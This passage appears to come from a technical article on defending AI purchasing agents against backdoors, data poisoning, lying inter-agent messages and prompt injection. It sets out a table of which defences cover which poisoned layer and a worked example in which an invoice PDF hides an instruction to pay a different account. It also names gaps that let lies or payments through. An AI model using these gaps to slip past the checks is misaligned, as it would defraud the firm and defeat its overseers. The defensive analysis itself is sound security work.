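| Agent2Agent, a common message protocol, without further checks | 712 |
| Six existing protocols, modelled from their specifications | 504 to 712 |
| Three of those protocols combined | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

The combined protocols still accepted 51.3% of the lies, because none of them ties a claim to a record written by somebody other than the sender. Ghosh had aimed for Proof-Carrying Messages to accept no lies, but 10 got past it, all using outdated evidence. For example, a sender cited tests that a program had passed before a change made it fail them. The protocol also failed to prove 2 of 78 honest claims, both about websites that had answered with an error. Since Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, other people might find more lies that it misses.

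The protocol treats the sending agent as fully hostile, so its guarantee doesn't weaken if every agent has the same backdoor. The guarantee does depend on the signer. In the current version, one key signs the messages, the permissions and the log, so anyone who steals it can forge all three.

A proven claim shows only that something happened. A purchasing agent could prove that it wrote a delivery record even if a clerk has since corrected that record. An approval may also cover more than the clerk intended, because it applies to every later request with the same details. The packaging supplier may well send two invoices for €4,200, so the approved request has to include the invoice number. If the clerk approved the wrong account, the protocol will still prove the approval.

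### Which defence covers which layer

In the next table, "certified" means that a proof establishes the defence's stated property, provided the assumption in the cell holds. "Reduced" means that attacks succeeded less often in tests.

| Poisoned layer | Adversarial training and data cleaning | Voting over shards | Signatures and scans | Voting and labels for documents and memory | Information-flow control | Proof before each action |
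|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Not covered: the search misses the trigger | Not covered: all voters share the base | Not covered: the scanner expects poison from fine-tuning | Not covered: one model reads everything | Not covered: the design trusts the planner | Certified: the clauses rule out the harm |
| Fine-tuning data | Reduced: the attacker doesn't anticipate the cleaning | Certified: few poisoned examples, clean base | Reduced: the model memorised the poison | Not covered: one model reads everything | Not covered: the design trusts the planner | Certified: the clauses rule out the harm |
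| Weights | Not covered: the edit comes after training | Not covered: the edit comes after training | Certified: the publisher signed a clean file | Not covered: one model reads everything | Not covered: the design trusts the planner | Certified: the agent has no other way to pay |
| Retrieved documents | Reduced: attacks resemble those tested | Not covered: clean voters read the same text | Not covered: a signed document can be false | Certified: few poisoned passages, or correct labels | Certified: correct labels and policy | Certified: the payee list has another source |
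| Memory | Not covered: a false fact needs no instruction | Not covered: clean voters read the same note | Not covered: the agent's false notes get valid codes | Certified: few bad entries, or correct labels | Certified: labels survive storage | Certified: the ledger is outside the memory |
| Tool descriptions | Not covered: tests hid text in tool responses | Not covered: clean voters read the same text | Not covered: the provider can sign a malicious text | Not covered: every run includes the description | Not covered: the planner reads the description | Certified: the tool behaves as modelled |
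| Code packages | Not covered: code can bypass the model | Not covered: code can bypass the model | Certified: the publisher's pipeline is clean | Not covered: code can bypass the model | Not covered: code can bypass the interpreter | Certified: the code can't reach the bank credentials |

Checking an agent's reasoning has no column because it doesn't protect a particular layer.

Every entry in the last column is certified because that column's guarantee holds for any agent, even a malicious one. But the guarantee covers only what the clauses state. It is also the only certificate against poison in the pretraining corpus, so if an agent poisoned that way reaches the bank by a route the clauses don't cover, no other certificate limits the damage.

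### One invoice and a full set of defences

Suppose the firm limits the agent to €10,000 of payments a week and has already paid €3,000. The packaging supplier sends its invoice for €4,200 as a PDF, which contains a hidden instruction to pay the account ending in 902.

1. Before starting the agent, the harness compares the fingerprints of the model and the code packages with the versions the firm approved. The agent that runs is then the one the vendor scanned and tested, though it may still contain a backdoor.
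2. The clerk selects the supplier and the invoice number on a form. The planner sees this request but not the PDF.
3. A quarantined model without tools reads the PDF, including the hidden instruction, and returns an amount of €4,200, which the harness labels untrusted.
4. The harness itself takes the account ending in 417 from the supplier register, not from the agent's memory, and looks up the order and the delivery record.
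5. The purchasing agent reports that a clerk has approved the payment. The harness checks the evidence in the message and confirms that the approval names this supplier, amount and invoice number.
6. The agent requests the payment and attaches a proof. The Airlock confirms that the account is on the approved list, the amount matches an unpaid order and the weekly total would be €7,200. It then sends the payment.

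If a backdoor makes the planner request a payment to the account ending in 902, step 6 stops the payment. A false note about a new bank account fails at step 4. The 10.4% bound for memory isn't used in the calculation for the account number, because the firm doesn't let the agent recall account numbers from memory. If it did, the bound over 20 invoices could be as weak as 89%.

An accomplice who is a registered supplier can still take up to the remaining €2,800 that week if he also forges an order, a delivery record and an approval. A thief who persuades an employee to change the register gets past every step. The firm can reduce that risk by requiring a second employee to phone the supplier before any change, but no certificate covers the call.

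The defences also share a point of failure if one administrator can edit the register, replace the Airlock's software and manage the signer's keys, because a single stolen password would defeat steps 4, 5 and 6. Dividing those permissions among three people would probably protect the firm better than another filter on its invoices.
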